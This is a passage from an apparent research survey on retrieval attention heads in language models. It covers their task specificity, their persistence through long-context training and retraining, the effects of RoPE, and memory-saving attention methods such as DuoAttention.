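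Sometimes the heads also found the right place when no phrase was repeated. After "to pay the", they picked out an earlier "the" in "to tell the coach", from the same scene. Oskin compared the heads with a rule that always chooses the longest matching phrase. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads pointed to a word to copy, they were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four fifths of those, the words before the two occurrences of the repeated word didn't match at all. This could count as two jobs, matching phrases and matching content, or as one job with a flexible criterion for a match, as with the rhyme head. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so it isn't clear how much the model depends on either kind of matching.

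Averaging a head's behaviour over a broad range of text can miss one of its jobs, just as narrow tests can. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicted heads' outputs on ordinary text from their average behaviour. In a Gemma model, the heads that could carry a task from one prompt to another were among the easiest to predict, because they rarely do that job on ordinary text.

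### Do different tasks use the same parts?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units that seemed to contribute most. A unit was either a component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) or a single neuron inside an MLP. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples.

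They measured reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy lost on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs an average of 59, the gap is one point. They found the circuits with EAP-IG and with RelP, another method based on gradients:

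| Units | Method | Median reuse across examples | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Examples of the same task share most of their components, but ablating a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit does. Neurons rarely recur from one example to the next, but those that do are much more specific to their task.

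This is only weak evidence that attention heads are general-purpose components, because most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The average circuit included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks for an addition problem and about 22 for an indirect-object prompt. Disabling that many would ruin almost any task, so the gap would be close to zero even if every task used its own heads. The neuron results don't strengthen the evidence, because they leave out attention heads.

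The heads overlapped much less. They made up more than half of every EAP-IG circuit in the Llama and Qwen models. The published sizes imply that Llama-3.2-3B's indirect-object circuit had about 40 heads. Only three of them were in all six circuits. One of the three is mainly an attention sink. Another, in layer 15, attends to whatever the task is about. From the last position of the prompt, it put 47% of its attention on the names in indirect-object prompts and 34% on the digits in addition problems. This head may be as general as Haiku's answer-selection head, but Li and Subramani measured only its attention, on 16 prompts per task.

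They also ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, which included most of the heads. If each task relied on its own heads, this should have most hurt the task whose circuit contained them. It did for addition, but elsewhere it hurt other tasks about as much. For the indirect-object and colour tasks, it did little more damage than ablating random components. Backup heads or errors in selecting the circuits could explain this result. The two methods often disagreed, and their circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Ablating only the heads in each circuit, while leaving every MLP block intact, would better test whether retrieval heads are specific to a task.

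### Heads that are active on code and dormant on prose

The kind of text can also determine whether a head is active. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to an attention sink. Setting the head's output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had almost no effect on Wikipedia text. Many other heads also depended on the type of text, but in ways that were harder to describe.

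The study used a small one-layer transformer to explain how such heads develop. Its head learned to copy an earlier letter after three trigger characters, and its output was not useful elsewhere. Training moved the unneeded attention to the first token and shrank that token's value vector, so attention there added even less to the head's output. This attention sink did not form when the model used a version of attention whose weights can all be zero.

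Inactive heads can be hard to identify from attention alone, because a head can spread its attention over several positions and still output almost nothing if their value vectors are small. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, therefore compared the size of each head's output with that of other heads in its layer. They selected the inactive heads separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could switch off more than 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, within 1% of normal. MMLU questions are short, so the same heads could still be necessary for finding a fact in a long document.

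Most heads may rarely be completely dormant. In Oskin's passages from novels, the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks for only 3.8% of tokens, although a quarter of heads did so for more than 22.6%.

Kamradt's needle test hides the text to be retrieved among essays, so it could miss a head that retrieves only from code. Some methods for shrinking models might permanently remove a head because it is idle on one kind of text, which would be risky because the head might be active on another.

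### Is the head the right unit?

A head can do several unrelated jobs without mixing them because it can write in many directions. For example, later layers can read the direction it uses for years and ignore the one it uses for split words. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head with several jobs may be a bundle of smaller units that researchers could separate.

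Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to find such units in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and trained the split so that each input needs only a few pieces. The model should still work when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

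Every query and key piece spanned more than one head. One query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads where it had been strong. If larger models also spread this job over several heads, that could explain why ablating one previous-token head in GPT-2 small barely affected copying.

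In the very small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the strongest previous-token head gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It also attended to punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece. A job can therefore extend over several heads, and even a piece smaller than a head can contribute to two jobs. However, Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a large model of a job that makes sense only when several heads are considered together.

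Directions inside a head are another candidate for the unit that keeps one job. Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for every prompt, split each QK circuit into pairs of directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tested this kind of split in a toy model. A few pairs accounted for the head's attention only when the features the head responds to were present, which suggests that the pairs correspond to particular conditions for attending. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels each direction separately. Its "Halloween head", for example, also has directions concerned with position.

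Using smaller units doesn't necessarily make a circuit more stable. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with features in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as task-specific as neurons, but only slightly more consistent across examples. Some of the variation across examples is unavoidable, because a prompt about Frodo activates different features from one about Mary even if the model handles both names the same way.

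The constant part of a head's behavior is how strongly each pair of features makes it attend, $(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$. This is constant because the weights are, so it can't settle whether retrieval uses fixed circuits or context-dependent components. It is still unknown whether a short list of such pairs, chosen on one kind of document, accounts for retrieval from other kinds. Researchers could test this by removing only those directions from the heads. If the model then failed to retrieve from new documents but the heads still did their other jobs, the directions would be a better unit for describing retrieval than the head.

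## Do retrieval heads survive further training and retraining?

Most of the experiments so far examined one finished model at a time. But developers usually keep training a model after pretraining, its main training run, and they also train new models from scratch. Retrieval heads persist if the same heads still retrieve after a model's further training, and they recur if heads of the same kind appear in an independently trained model. There is good evidence that retrieval heads persist when developers train a model on longer texts. Similar kinds of heads also recur in independently trained models, but often in different places.

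### Training on longer texts

The high correlations between base models and their variants suggest that retrieval heads persist, but a correlation doesn't show which heads a model gained or lost. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) checked this head by head in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then on another 8 billion in sequences of about 262,000. Only six of the 24 layers could attend to the whole text.

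They wanted to know whether a few wide heads retrieve better than many narrow ones, so they varied the head dimension, which is the length of a head's query and key vectors. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its copying score on needle tests was at least 0.1. The counts below are averages over three training runs:

| Head dimension | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads before long-context training | Retrieval heads after | Retrieval heads at both stages |
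|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Across all nine runs, 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads still qualified after the long-context training, and 14 new ones joined them. The new heads are less certain than the retained ones. Tokui and colleagues artificially sharpened the models' attention at distant positions before that training but not after, so the two counts come from slightly different tests. A head could also count as new by moving from just below the threshold to just above it.

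They then repeated the long-context training with every head's query, key, value and output matrices frozen, though the models could still rescale their queries and keys. The narrow-head models still went from four retrieval heads to seven on average. Of the 65 heads that qualified after ordinary training, 60 also qualified after this restricted training. A head can therefore become a retrieval head while its own matrices stay the same, because the embeddings and MLPs change what it reads.

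In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar persistence in a much larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. They trained it on 200 billion more tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and ranked its heads by copying score at six points. Of the top 30 heads before this training, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29 of the 30 stayed the same. Two random sets of 30 heads would share about one.

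Small changes at each stage could add up. If a different head left the list every time, only 17 of the original 30 would remain at the end. The true number is probably higher, since heads near the cut-off can drop out and come back. The number of retrieval heads and their scores also rose during training. Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve and that long-context training strengthens them. Neither they nor Tokui and colleagues ablated the heads at both stages, so it isn't clear whether the models relied on them equally before and after.

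### Fine-tuning can change a head's role

The indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small copies the name that occurs only once, provides more direct evidence. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned the model on this task for up to 100 passes through the data and traced its circuit at several points. The original heads performed their functions more strongly, and other heads began to perform the same functions. After three passes, the original circuit still produced about 81% of the new circuit's preference for the right name.

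One backup head in layer 10 became a name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The mechanism persisted, but a list of name movers made before fine-tuning would have missed this head. Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with a random name, and the name movers stopped copying the correct name. Retraining on correct sentences for a few passes restored the original mechanism.

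Heads can also change function, as when some of Pythia's induction heads became function-vector heads during pretraining. It is therefore worth checking whether retrieval heads persist after each kind of training, even though the results for long texts are encouraging.

### How rotary position encoding affects retrieval

Extending a model's context often involves changing how it encodes word order. Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query at position $i$ with a key at position $j$, only the distance between them affects the relative rotation:

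$$\sum_p q_i^{(p)}\cdot R\big((j-i)\,\omega_p\big)\,k_j^{(p)},\qquad \omega_p=\theta^{-2p/d}$$

Here $q_i^{(p)}$ and $k_j^{(p)}$ are the pairs with index $p$, $R$ rotates a pair by the given angle, $d$ is the head dimension, and $\theta$ is a base the developers choose. The first pair completes a full turn about every six tokens. With a head dimension of 128, the last pair takes about 54,000 tokens if $\theta$ is 10,000, and about 2.6 million if $\theta$ is 500,000. The slow pairs turn so little that they can still match a query to a key thousands of tokens away.

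Liang and colleagues raised $\theta$ from 500,000 to 2 million for their long-context training. Most of the top retrieval heads stayed on the list after this change too, although the increase may explain why the list changed most in the first 20 billion tokens.

One might worry that a large $\theta$ stops retrieval heads from forming at all. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* tested this by counting heads whose strongest attention often falls on the needle:

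| Model | $\theta$ | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The comparison shows no sign that a larger $\theta$ prevents retrieval heads, but it can't isolate the effect of $\theta$ because the models also differ in training data and architecture. OLMo-2 has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as Llama-3.1 with the same $\theta$, so there is little reason to expect a fixed number across models.

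The study also tested which parts of the encoding retrieval depends on. In OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of each head's 128 dimensions reduced needle accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions in each head left it at 98%. Zeroing slow dimensions in half of the detected retrieval heads also reduced accuracy in Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Mistral models. In Mistral, zeroing them in other heads initially reduced accuracy even more, but when the study chose the heads by a copying score instead, the damage was specific to retrieval heads.

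Independently developed models therefore share a dependence on slow rotations. This doesn't show that they find the needle in the same way, because almost any mechanism that matches distant tokens under RoPE would need dimensions that still work at long range.

### Do heads keep their jobs during pretraining?

Retrieval heads may be less stable during pretraining than afterwards. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* counted them in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The count stayed at about 100 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. It fell to 112 at one checkpoint and then recovered.

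About 100 heads already qualified as retrieval heads long before the jump, although the paper describes retrieval heads as forming late and abruptly. The finished model has only 87, as the table above shows. The difference could come from later training or from the test settings, because the count depends on text length and the threshold. The count also can't show whether the early heads are still among the later ones, and all the checkpoints come from a single training run.

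*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked which heads do which job in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. At each checkpoint, the study searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens across model sizes, around the time the models learned the indirect-object task.

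Some heads later did less of their original job, and other heads took it over. The models still performed the task, and the study found that the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable, though components could still change substantially late in pretraining.

So the same algorithm can persist when the heads that implement it change, at least if we describe it by the roles in the circuit, such as finding a repeated name and copying the other one. This is compatible with the near-complete retention during long-context training, because heads probably change roles more easily during pretraining, when these mechanisms first form, than in a later stage that starts from a working model.

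### Matching heads between training runs

Bali and colleagues trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 million to 124 million parameters. The versions also differed in number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. The researchers trained each version 50 times, or five times for the 12-layer models, changing only the random seed. Because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, they matched heads in different runs by their attention patterns.

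For a head $h$ in run $m$, they calculated

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\max_{h'}\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big)\right]$$

where $P$ is a set of prompts, $N$ is the number of runs and $A_h^m(p)$ is the head's full table of attention weights on prompt $p$. They compared this table with that of every head $h'$ in the same layer of another run, averaged the similarity over the prompts and kept the best match. They then averaged the best matches over all the other runs. If a head's best matches in three other runs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7.

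In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the heads had not simply moved to another layer. The instability of middle layers is a concern for retrieval because, in larger models, many heads that attend from a question to the relevant passage are in those layers.

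However, the scores don't establish a one-to-one match, because two heads in one run can both match the same head in another. Bali and colleagues also found that heads resemble one another more within the early and late layers than within the middle layers. A close match is therefore easier to find in the early and late layers, even if no head has a unique counterpart.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Heads have more ways to differ on longer prompts, but the measure exaggerates the decline. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token must agree at the first two positions, where both attend to the first token. That overlap alone gives them a similarity of 0.4 on a 5-token prompt but 0.04 on a 50-token prompt. The decline is therefore weak evidence that long-context retrieval would be especially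 unstable.

In the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, heads were much more stable between runs with the AdamW optimiser than with Adam. AdamW is based on Adam and uses a form of weight decay that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. How much heads vary between runs therefore depends partly on training choices. Tokui and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so the least stable results from Adam may not apply to their models.

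Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the attention heads. That would make sense if different combinations of heads write similar information. However, Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They compared attention patterns on short prompts and did not test whether matched heads retrieve the same information from a document.

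### Similar timing, different places

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that heads in two models can correspond in several ways. They may do the same job, emerge at the same time, occupy similar positions, interact similarly with other components or have similar weights. Two models could match in one of these ways and differ in the others.

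Trott tested the timing and position of previous-token heads, which supply the first step of an induction circuit. The test covered nine training runs for each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average attention from each token to the one before it in ten English stories.

Strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in each run's highest score. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. But the heads varied in position. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

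Trott used whichever head had the highest score in each run, so the timing could agree across runs even if different heads led. Trott also measured attention without ablating the heads, so the result doesn't show that they play the same role in each model.

Sometimes retraining causes attention to specialise in a different layer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a small model from one extra training run was about as accurate over long distances as those from the other runs, but its attention had specialised in layer 0 instead of layer 1. Matching heads layer by layer would miss that correspondence.

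### What carries over to another model

A list of a model's retrieval heads is a good starting point for later versions of that model, though it may need some additions. The list doesn't carry over to an independently trained model, so a researcher would have to find the heads again. The researcher can still expect to find heads that copy from distant text, and can perhaps predict roughly when simpler components such as previous-token heads will appear during training. The timing of retrieval heads is less certain, because the evidence comes from one OLMo-2 run.

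Even the number of retrieval heads may differ from one training run to another. Tokui and colleagues' three runs with 128-dimensional heads had nine, six and six retrieval heads after long-context training. The run with nine had the lowest score on a set of long-context tasks, 25.5 out of 100, while one of the runs with six had the highest, 40.1. Three runs are too few to establish a relationship, but having more retrieval heads doesn't guarantee better retrieval.

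## What does each account mean for interpreting and running long-context models?

If the same few heads retrieve information from every text, engineers can save memory by letting only those heads attend to the whole input. If the retrieving heads change with the context, this shortcut should fail on some prompts. Several teams have built systems on one assumption or the other, so their results also test the two accounts. Fixed sets of heads have worked well on average, but with large performance losses on some tasks. Systems that adapt to each input often recover part of those losses.

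### Saving memory with a fixed set of heads

A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and four heads share each set. For every token, a set stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, so each token takes 32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. For a text of about a million tokens, the cache takes 137 GB, which is more than an 80 GB processor can hold.

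Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, shrank the cache by dividing the heads into two types. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of the whole text. Streaming heads keep only those of the first tokens, which act as attention sinks, and of the most recent few hundred. To sort the heads, the researchers froze the model and trained one number per set of keys and values, a gate $\alpha_h$ that mixes the two kinds of output:

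$$\text{output}_h=\alpha_h\,\text{full}_h+(1-\alpha_h)\,\text{streaming}_h$$

The training text contained ten random 32-word passkeys, which the model had to recall. Training kept the model's final hidden states close to their original values during recall, while a penalty pushed every gate towards zero. A gate therefore stays high only if hiding the middle of the text from that head changes those hidden states. The copying score doesn't measure this effect.

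Xiao and colleagues kept the full cache for 25% of the heads in a version of Llama-2-7B and for 50% in a version of Llama-3-8B. Both models did about as well as with full attention on the needle test and on most tasks in LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. The needle test for Llama-3 used lengths of up to a million tokens. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in Llama-2 and 1.67 in Llama-3.

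These results support a fixed division of labour, but not a small set of retrieving heads. Only 3% to 6% of heads pass the copying test, and about 10% account for most step-by-step copying in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the difference comes from shared keys. In Llama-3, four heads share each set of keys, so the cache has to keep the whole set even if only one of them retrieves. Streaming is also milder than ablation, because the heads still process recent text.

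Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, sorted heads without running the model on any text. They took each head's QK circuit, $W_K^\top W_Q$, and computed its effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the circuit's $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all its singular values. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. A low rank means a few kinds of match dominate the head's attention, and the researchers treated such heads as retrieval heads. With half of the heads restricted to streaming, the models kept 96.5% of their LongBench performance on average. Llama-3.1-8B quickly lost the ability to recall a passkey from a 32,000-token text when low-rank heads were restricted first, but restricting high-rank heads first had little effect.

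A head's capacity to retrieve from far away therefore seems to be largely a fixed property, visible in the weights. That capacity doesn't determine which of the capable heads retrieve a given token, so the active heads could still vary within a fixed pool.

### Losses behind a good average

*Flux Attention* (2026) gives DuoAttention's scores for individual LongBench tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, with half of the heads restricted:

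| Task | Full attention | DuoAttention |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 59.6 | 49.7 |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 44.1 | 34.6 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| RepoBench-P (completing code) | 47.8 | 53.6 |
| Reported average of all tasks | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The average fell by only 1.2 points because better code completion offset losses of almost ten points on questions that require finding particular facts. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the restricted heads hardly matter.

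However, the fixed set may not cause all of the losses. In a related study with the same model and benchmark, DuoAttention averaged 48.7 on Qasper and another single-document task with 70% of the heads restricted. In *Flux Attention*, it averaged 42.7 on the same tasks with 50% restricted. Letting more heads see the whole text shouldn't make answers worse, so differences in how the two studies trained or configured DuoAttention probably explain some of the loss.

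### Choosing heads for each prompt

The related study is by Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Attention*, who added a small router to each layer. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods like DuoAttention, which settle the division of heads before the model runs. The router examines the prompt's keys and gives each set of keys and values either full or sparse attention. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, which tests retrieval and tracking in texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens:

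| Method | Share with full attention | What the other heads can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | – | 83.5 |
| DuoAttention | 30% | First and recent tokens | 62.9 |
| Elastic Attention | 35% | First and recent tokens | 72.9 |
| Elastic Attention | 28% | Selected blocks of text | 81.8 |

Choosing heads for each prompt raised the score by ten points, although the slightly larger share of heads with full attention may have contributed. Letting the restricted heads read selected blocks from anywhere in the text raised it by almost nine more. Which tokens the restricted heads can read may therefore matter about as much as which heads get full attention.

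In Qwen3-4B, the router gave some heads full attention on all six types of task, gave others full attention on none, and switched the rest depending on the task. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the copying score, a fixed core of heads with a changing group around it. But the switching comes partly from the training, because Tang and colleagues set the router different targets for question answering and for tasks such as summarisation.

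Switching individual heads can also waste time, because the processor finishes the restricted heads in a layer quickly and then waits for the full ones. *Flux Attention* therefore switches whole layers, and sets them only once per prompt. Another option is to vary which tokens each query attends to, instead of switching heads. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a learned component scores every earlier token and keeps the highest-scoring ones for each query. *MISA* (2026) describes this method as matching the quality of full attention at production scale.

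### Improving answers with a fixed list

Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, uses the same QRHead heads for every task, chosen on one set of questions, but selects new tokens to emphasize at each step. Before generating each token, the model first runs only as far as its middle layers. DySCO averages the chosen heads' attention, including some from earlier steps, and selects the tokens that received most of it. It then adds $\log\beta$ to the selected tokens' attention scores in every head, and the model runs in full to generate the next token. If $\beta$ is 2 and DySCO selects a single token with an attention weight of 0.10, its weight rises to 0.20/1.10, or about 0.18.

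At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts. The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered, using shorter texts:

| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Tracing a path through links, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 43.4 | 19 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 |
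| DySCO with tokens selected once, at the start | 47.5 | 23 |

Random heads produced almost half of the gain on LongBench v2 but almost none on path tracing, where the model needs a different link at each step. One list of heads can therefore be useful throughout an answer, because the heads attend to different tokens as it progresses. Ye and colleagues did not test whether choosing new heads at each step would work better.

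Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to train better models. For each of about 294,000 chat instructions, they generated one answer with the intact model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the first. Llama-3.1-8B's average on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens, and its score for citing sources rose from 3.1 to 5.3. When they masked the same number of other heads instead, the average rose to 47.2, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on retrieval heads.

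Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.9 points, slightly less than the 1.1 points it gained when Ma and Okazaki masked random heads. They suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, as in Llama. In Qwen3, retrieval scores are less concentrated, so other heads can compensate for the masked ones, and the answers with and without masking differ less. This is plausible, but they tested only four models.

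Training also strengthened the existing retrieval heads. The average copying score of Llama's 40 masked heads rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. This is further evidence that retrieval heads persist through training, although it doesn't show that these heads caused the better answers.

### Choosing heads at every step

Lin and colleagues compared static heads with heads chosen during generation in a trial on HotpotQA. The model first drafts text with the document hidden. If a separate check flags part of the draft as unreliable, the system returns to the start of that sentence and finds the positions in the document that five chosen heads attend to most. It then lets the model see only the text around those positions while it rewrites. The five heads came from a static list, from a random draw, or from the probe that predicts which heads are active. The scores are F1,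 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Static heads | Fixed random heads | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 | 0.233 |

Choosing heads at each step clearly helped only one model, and it hurt Llama-3.2-3B by about as much. The gains in three other models were small and may be noise. All the published exact-match scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that the trial had 500 questions. If so, the method got only four more questions exactly right in Qwen3-8B, three more in Llama-2-13B and eight more in Phi-4-mini. In Llama-2-13B, random heads did almost as well as chosen ones, so the trial could hardly distinguish a good list of heads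 from a bad one.

The advantage of choosing heads at each step almost disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B when the system used ten heads instead of five. F1 was then 0.388 with heads chosen at each step, 0.377 with static heads and 0.381 with random heads redrawn at each step. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to noise from heads that aren't retrieving. That is hard to reconcile with their own needle tests, where about 13 heads were active at an average step, or with the success of QRHead, which searches documents with 16 heads in the same model. Some other feature of the system may explain the lower scores. The probe was also trained on HotpotQA, which may have given it an advantage over the static list.

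The trial is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step selection is better, and it doesn't establish that a static list is just as good.

### Rare heads and idle heads

When a system works with a fixed set of heads, that set is good enough on average for the tasks tested, but other heads may still matter. Suppose a model can't answer any question about a table without one of the excluded heads. If 1% of the test questions involve tables, excluding that head lowers accuracy by at most one point, which is less than the drop in DuoAttention's average.

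DuoAttention's training would also miss such a head. The passkeys contain no tables, so restricting the head would not affect their recall, and the penalty would push its gate to zero. Lin and colleagues warn of the same risk with other methods that remove heads of low average importance.

Reporting the worst results separately can reveal this kind of damage. *RouteSparse* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting which tokens each head in Llama-3.1-8B attends to while the model processes a 128,000-token prompt. One gives each head a fixed type of attention pattern, and the other chooses the pattern for each input. On RULER, fixed patterns lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but by 4.8 points on the worst-affected tenth of prompts. Choosing patterns for each input reduced these losses to 0.2 and 0.9 points. When the prompts also differed in length and kind of text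 from those used to set up the methods, the average losses were 6.4 points with fixed patterns and 2.0 with chosen ones.

Much of the protection came from falling back to full attention when the system was uncertain, which happened in 6.8% of cases. Without the fallback, the worst-affected prompts still lost 3.7 points. Engineers who use a fixed set of heads could add a similar fallback so that they don't need to predict every rare head.

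The same caution applies to interpretation. A head may be inactive because the text contains no code, because a stronger head is performing the same function, or because the current token is a comma. On the fixed-set account, a researcher could study a short list of heads once and use the findings to explain answers to new prompts. On the context-dependent account, the list is only a starting point, and the researcher has to identify which heads contributed to each answer.

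### When missing retrieval is a warning sign

Lin and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a model may be hallucinating if it shows no retrieval activity while stating a fact. This signal should be most useful when the model can get the answer only by copying it, as with an account number or a quoted clause. If no head in a broad pool attends to the document while the model writes an account number, the model probably invented the number.

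The signal is much weaker for paraphrases. If a contract gives a notice period of "three months" and the model generates "a quarter of a year", the copying score may be zero even though the document supports the answer. The model may also have retrieved the information while processing the prompt, before it generated any output. A monitor that tracks only a few static heads would raise further false alarms when other heads retrieve the information.

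Retrieval activity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a head can copy from the wrong clause. In the path-tracing task, the retrieval heads usually kept ranking the correct link near the top even when Qwen3-8B chose wrongly. But Ye and colleagues found that the heads' attention to the correct link fell sharply as the text grew longer, while single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. Before relying on retrieval activity to warn of wrong answers, developers would need to measure its false alarms and misses on answers that people have checked against the documents.

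### Measuring and guaranteeing stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures how much a circuit changes between versions of a task. Instead of deciding whether each edge belongs to the circuit, the method gives every edge $e$ a score for each subtask $s$:

$$c_s(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

$L$ measures the model's performance on question $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $M_{\setminus e}$ is the model without edge $e$. For each pair of subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score and correlates the two rankings. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation exceeds a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

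Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. One group contained problems with the longer number first, and another contained problems with the longer number second. Swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for some pairs of subtasks, so the change in circuits coincided with a failure to treat a + b like b + a. At a threshold of 0.4, however, all 64 subtasks formed one group, so researchers should report the correlations as well as the number of groups. A similar test of retrieval could use different document layouts as the subtasks.

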